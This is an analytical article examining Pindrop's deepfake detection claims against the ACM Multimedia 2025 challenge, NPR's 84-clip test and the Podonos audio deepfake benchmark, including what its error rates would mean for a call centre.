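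Pindrop's data suggest that one in six job applicants shows signs of digital manipulation, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available*. Such signs don't prove that an applicant is an impostor, and the article doesn't explain what counts as manipulation or which employers the data cover. Companies that already suspect fake applicants are more likely to buy a detector, so the rate among Pindrop's customers may be higher than elsewhere.

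Pindrop does not appear to publish a list price for Pulse for Meetings. According to Webex App Hub, customers can request a price and need both a Pulse licence and a paid Webex licence. On AWS Marketplace, Pindrop offers custom pricing through private deals.

### The ACM Multimedia 2025 challenge

When it made Pulse for Meetings generally available, Pindrop said that it had "ranked as the top commercial solution" for video detection in a 2025 challenge at ACM Multimedia, an academic conference. ACM Multimedia's *2025 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge* (2025) describes the challenge's two tasks as deciding whether a video of a single speaker is a deepfake and finding when the fake part starts and ends.

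The organisers built a collection of about two million clips, described in *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025). They used a language model to reverse the meaning of what a speaker had said by replacing, inserting or deleting a few words. Other software then generated the new speech and matching lip movements, although in some clips only the sound or only the picture was fake. In the training and validation clips, the fake segments lasted 0.33 seconds on average.

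| Team | Classifying videos (AUC, %) | Locating fake segments (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| XJTU SunFlower Lab | 97.83 | Not in the top five |
| WHU_SPEECH | 93.07 | 41.30 |
| KLASS | 92.78 | 35.36 |
| Pindrop Labs | 92.49 | 67.20 |
| Mizhi Labs | 91.78 | 55.00 |
| Purdue-M2 | Not in the top five | 50.87 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 55.09 | 14.71 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how often a detector gives a randomly chosen fake video a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. Pindrop's system scored the real video higher in about one pair in 13, compared with one in 46 for the winner.

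Pindrop came fourth at classifying videos and first, by a wide margin, at locating the fake segments. Cai and colleagues do not rank commercial entrants separately. Pindrop's phrase "top commercial" leaves out three teams that did better if "video detection" means classifying videos, and understates its first place if it means locating fake segments.

For the second task, Pindrop's researchers combined two audio networks with one that analyses lip movements (Klein, Tak and colleagues, 2025, *Pindrop it!*). Each network estimates how likely each 20- or 40-millisecond slice is to be fake and how far it is from the start and end of the fake segment. The software then combines overlapping estimates from all three networks.

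The score depends on how precisely the system marks where fake speech starts and ends. If the fake part runs from 2.00 to 2.33 seconds and the system marks 2.05 to 2.40, the two intervals share 0.28 of the 0.40 seconds they cover together, an overlap of 70%. This counts as a success when the required overlap is 50% but not when it is 75%. Pindrop's average precision, which falls when the system marks real speech as fake, was 77.94% with a required overlap of 50% and 34.27% with one of 95%.

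Pindrop did worse on the test than on its validation data, which had the same speakers and manipulation methods as the training data. Its AUC fell from 99.77% to 92.49%, and its location score from 89.17 to 67.20. Klein and colleagues call the location score "slightly lower", which understates a 22-point drop. They attribute the drop to the test's new speakers and manipulation techniques, the same kind of change that makes speech from unseen engines difficult to detect.

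The result is good evidence of the team's skill at finding small edits in recordings, but weak evidence about Pulse for Meetings. The researchers trained the system on the challenge's own data and do not present it as the commercial product. The visual fakes changed lip movements, whereas the product is also supposed to catch swapped faces and entirely artificial avatars. For the first task, the lip-movement networks analysed the whole video before scoring it, which is impossible during a live meeting.

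## The accuracy claims and the outside tests

### Pindrop's own figures

Pindrop advertises that Pulse detects 99% of synthetic speech from known engines and over 90% from unseen ones, and wrongly flags less than 1% of real speech. The figures come from tests on the company's own 20 million audio samples, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or see how much of the audio was real speech.

Pindrop's pages give different numbers of engines, from more than 120 in these tests to the more than 370 that Shahbuddin gives for training. In an April 2024 article about OpenAI's Voice Engine, Khoury gives a figure of more than 350 for both testing and training. The count matters because it determines which engines are "known", and so whether a customer should expect the 99% rate or the 90% one.

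In Pindrop's 2024 fraud report, according to Biometric Update, voice biometrics alone identified 88% of deepfakes, liveness detection alone 98.3%, and liveness detection combined with other factors 99.2%. If voice biometrics and liveness detection failed independently, only about 0.2% of deepfakes would get past both, but the combined system missed 0.8%. Assuming Pindrop measured all three rates on the same recordings, a deepfake that gets past one check is more likely than average to get past the other.

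Khoury's article describes one test in more detail. Pindrop generated 10,000 clips with an earlier OpenAI engine, using six ready-made voices and an average of 4.74 seconds of speech per clip. At its default thresholds, Pulse labelled 98.23% of the clips synthetic, 0.14% not synthetic and 1.63% inconclusive. A call centre that let inconclusive callers through would have missed 1.77% of the clips.

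Every clip in the test was synthetic, so the test could not measure false positives, and a program that labelled everything synthetic would have scored 100%.

The detection rate is still impressive for an engine that Pulse had not been trained on, and well above the 90% that Pindrop advertises for such engines. But Pindrop's researchers estimated a 75% likelihood that the engine combined a version of XTTS, a freely available speech generator, with a common type of vocoder. If they were right, Pulse may already have learned to recognise some of the engine's components.

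Pindrop also publicises its results in an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That evaluation concerned AI-written text, as Sun, Afanaseva and colleagues explain, so it didn't test Pulse.

### NPR's 84 clips

In April 2024, NPR sent 84 short clips to Pindrop and two other companies. About half came from radio stories by three of its reporters. The rest were clones of the reporters' voices saying the same words, made with a commercial engine from PlayHT. Pulse classified 81 of the 84 clips correctly.

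Khoury (2024) said in *Pindrop® Pulse Excels in NPR Deepfake Detection Study* that Pulse caught every fake, although Pindrop had not trained it on PlayHT's engine. All three errors were therefore real voices flagged as fake, a false-positive rate of about 7% on roughly 42 real clips.

With so few clips, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Even so, a detector with a 1% rate would make three or more errors in 42 clips less than once in a hundred tests. That calculation assumes the clips were independent, but they were not, because one reporter with an unusual voice could have caused all three errors. The perfect score on fakes is compatible with an actual detection rate as low as 92%.

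Khoury argued that the three errors posed no security threat because the voices were genuine, and that a real caller would normally get a second chance to authenticate. His argument is reasonable for a bank that responds to an alert with another question, but less reassuring for a newsroom using Pulse Inspect, which could dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

Pindrop has also used the NPR test to claim a lead of more than 40 percentage points over its competitors. A footnote to Shahbuddin's article shows the calculation, which compares Pindrop's 81 correct answers with 47 for the "nearest competitor". The numbers match AI Voice Detector, the company that introduced an "inconclusive" category after its interview with NPR. The size of the lead depends heavily on how one treats its 32 inconclusive results:

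| Way of counting | Rival's correct answers | Pindrop's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive results count as failures | 47 of 84 (56%) | 40 points |
| Rival's original 60% threshold | 64 of 84 (76%) | 20 points |
| Inconclusive results left out | 47 of 52 (90%) | 6 points |

The footnote says that the 56% "excludes" inconclusive samples, but the calculation counts them as failures. This is defensible, since an inconclusive result doesn't answer the user's question, and Pindrop's 98.23% in the OpenAI test was calculated the same way. Leaving them out would make the rival look better than it should, because more than a third of its clips would go unscored. The fairest comparison uses the original threshold, where both products had to decide on every clip and Pindrop's lead is half as large.

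NPR called the experiment anecdotal rather than a formal test. Biometric Update reported that Pindrop was still advertising the 40-point lead in November 2025. In his article on OpenAI, Khoury also cites his account of the NPR test to support a claim of more than 95% accuracy against several leading engines, including ElevenLabs and Meta's Voicebox, although NPR had used only PlayHT.

### The Podonos benchmark

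Podonos, a start-up that evaluates voice AI, released a larger outside test in 2026. It created the test because vendors' accuracy figures all cluster around 99% but are not comparable. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* explains that each vendor chooses its own test clips and threshold.

The benchmark contains 4,524 English clips, half real and half synthetic, averaging 4.8 seconds. According to Selvarajan and colleagues, the real speech comes from three public collections and the synthetic speech from about 25 engines, including ElevenLabs and the freely available F5-TTS. Podonos converts the clips to six file formats and keeps the correct labels private. Most vendors, including Pindrop, run their own software on the clips and submit a verdict of real or fake for each one, which Podonos then scores.

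Pindrop was right about 95.05% of the clips. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the real ones, about 140 clips, and missed 3.7% of the synthetic ones, about 84. In June 2026 this put it fourth of 16 systems, behind Resemble AI, Whispeak and Aurigin AI, in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. By 29 October it was thirteenth of 28. The table shows the top thirteen in October, along with Corsound AI in sixteenth place:

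| October rank | System | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Time per clip (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 118 |
| 2 | Neural Defend ARCAS 90M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 89 |
| 3 | deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 50 |
| 4 | Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 399 |
| 5 | Hiya | 99.14% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 31 |
| 6 | Fennura | 98.63% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 553 |
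| 7 | Raid AI | 98.54% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 93 |
| 8 | Aurigin AI | 98.21% | 2.4% | 1.1% | Not given |
| 9 | Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1,164 |
| 10 | Whispeak | 97.70% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1,052 |
| 11 | Momenta | 97.46% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 42 |
| 12 | Pella Research pellav2 | 95.82% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 57 |
| 13 | Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 282 |
| 16 | Corsound AI | 87.79% | 1.0% | 23.1% | 180 |

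The October figures come from Selvarajan and colleagues, whose company, Neural Defend, tops the table. But Podonos' own summary of the release confirms the number of systems, Neural Defend's score and the count of 13 systems above 95%. Pindrop's results are also identical to those Podonos published in June, so it fell in the ranking because others overtook it, some with newer models.

Pindrop's gap to the leaders matters more than its exact rank. Chance could easily explain the difference between Pindrop and pellav2, which anyone can download, but not the gap between Pindrop and the top eleven. But Pindrop gave a verdict on every clip, while Hiya rejected 2.3% and Corsound 14.3%.

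Pulse caught 96.3% of the fakes, which is consistent with Pindrop's claims of 99% for known engines and 90% for unseen ones, since the test mixed the two. But allowing for chance, its false-positive rate on clips like these is between about 5% and 7%, close to the 7% in NPR's test and several times the advertised maximum of 1%. Four entries in the October table kept both error rates below 1%, so the advertised performance is attainable on this test.

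A higher threshold would reduce Pindrop's false positives, but nobody outside the company can tell how many more fakes it would then miss, because Podonos publishes each system's errors at only one setting. The increase could be large, since Corsound's system wrongly flagged only 1.0% of real clips but missed 23.1% of the fakes.

Pindrop's sales page for Pulse for Meetings says that Podonos ranked it as the "fastest most accurate commercial detector", a phrase that also appears on Pindrop's *Video conferencing security when you need it most*. In the benchmark's June results, three systems were more accurate than Pindrop and Corsound was faster. If the phrase means the fastest of the most accurate systems, it was defensible then, because Pindrop took 282 milliseconds per clip and the other three systems above 95% accuracy took at least 980. By October, seven entries were both faster and more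 accurate than Pindrop.

Even the June comparison of times is shaky. Selvarajan and colleagues report that Pindrop measured its own time on its own hardware, whereas Podonos measured Resemble's time and included the delay of sending clips over the internet.

Podonos scores the benchmark's verdicts but cannot confirm that they came from the product version customers use. Podonos has also worked with Resemble, and Resemble's speech generator, Chatterbox, produced some of the synthetic clips, which gave Resemble an advantage on those clips. That advantage can't explain Pindrop's false positives, because they involve only real speech.

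The clips may also be older than the benchmark. DFBench (2025), an earlier leaderboard, has exactly 4,524 unlabelled clips in the same six formats. If the two share a test set, vendors could have studied the clips long before Podonos published its first results.

Rankings can also change between speech datasets. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni et al., 2025) tested 15 systems, not including Pindrop's, on 14 public datasets. Resemble's detector had an equal error rate of 0% on one dataset and 33% on another. Pindrop might therefore do much better or worse on different audio, and phone calls are the obvious case to check.

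### What the error rates would mean for a call centre

Suppose a call centre receives one million calls, of which 1,000 are synthetic. The following figures are an illustration, using 1% as the upper limit of Pindrop's claim about false positives:

| Assumed rates | Synthetic calls caught | Synthetic calls missed | Genuine callers flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed, known engines (99% caught, 1% false positives) | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
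| Claimed, unseen engines (90% caught, 1% false positives) | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Podonos (96.3% caught, 6.2% false positives) | 963 | 37 | 61,938 | 1.5% |

At the claimed rates, about ten genuine callers set off an alarm for every synthetic one, compared with about 64 at the Podonos rates. If an agent spent 90 seconds asking security questions after each false alarm, the call centre would spend about 250 hours on them at the claimed rates and 1,550 at the Podonos rates.

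The difference between known and unseen engines matters much less for the agents' workload. Unseen engines raise the number of missed calls from 10 to 100, which is serious if each one could empty an account, but they hardly change the total number of alarms.

A buyer also needs the actual false-positive rate, because "less than 1%" covers a wide range of outcomes. At 0.1%, the call centre would flag only 999 genuine callers, and about half of its alarms would be correct.

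The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many calls are synthetic. If only 100 of the million calls were synthetic, the claimed rates would produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Pindrop estimated that one call in 756 was fraudulent at the end of 2023, according to Biometric Update, but that figure includes every kind of fraud.

### Whether the results apply to phone calls

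The Podonos clips are arguably the wrong test for a call centre because they are short recordings of clean speech. Pindrop has tuned Pulse for phone audio, and Pulse can keep scoring throughout a call.

Research supports the first part of this objection. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) reports that training detectors on synthetic speech passed through phone networks improved their accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on a real-world benchmark. The realistic audio helped more than a larger model did. Pindrop's call-centre recordings could give it a similar advantage.

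Phone audio is not easier in itself, though. Pindrop researchers Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes* that a phone line's narrow bandwidth and varying compression can reduce performance. Their study is about identifying the engine behind a fake, but both problems also affect the audio a detector receives.

Training a detector for phone audio doesn't necessarily make it worse on clean speech, and in Pindrop's 2020 experiment it slightly improved the result. Pindrop also sells Pulse for meetings, where the audio is often better than on a phone line. The company cites the Podonos result on that product's sales page, so it can hardly dismiss the benchmark as irrelevant.

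Khoury expected higher accuracy on clips slightly longer than NPR's, and more speech provides more evidence if Pulse combines it into one judgement. But if a single low score is enough to trigger an alert, false alarms become more likely on longer calls and recordings.

Pindrop's figures from live calls are better evidence for its claim about false positives. Pulse raised alerts on 0.68% of calls at one insurer and flagged about one call in 105 across Pindrop's customers. A detector that wrongly flagged 6.2% of genuine callers would have raised far more alerts. If the totals include only calls that Pulse scored, the false-positive rate on those calls must have been below 1%, as Pindrop says.

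Those figures still come from Pindrop, and the rates would be lower if the totals included calls in which the customer only pressed keys. They also don't show how many synthetic callers went undetected. With a threshold strict enough to keep alerts this rare, Pulse may miss more fakes than it did in the Podonos test, so a call centre can't assume it will get both the low alert rate and the 96.3% detection rate.

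Podonos has prepared a test that could measure both errors on phone audio. It converted the same 4,524 clips into two telephone versions, one with the narrow bandwidth of landlines and older mobile networks and one with the wider bandwidth of 4G and 5G calls. As of the October release, it had not published results for either.
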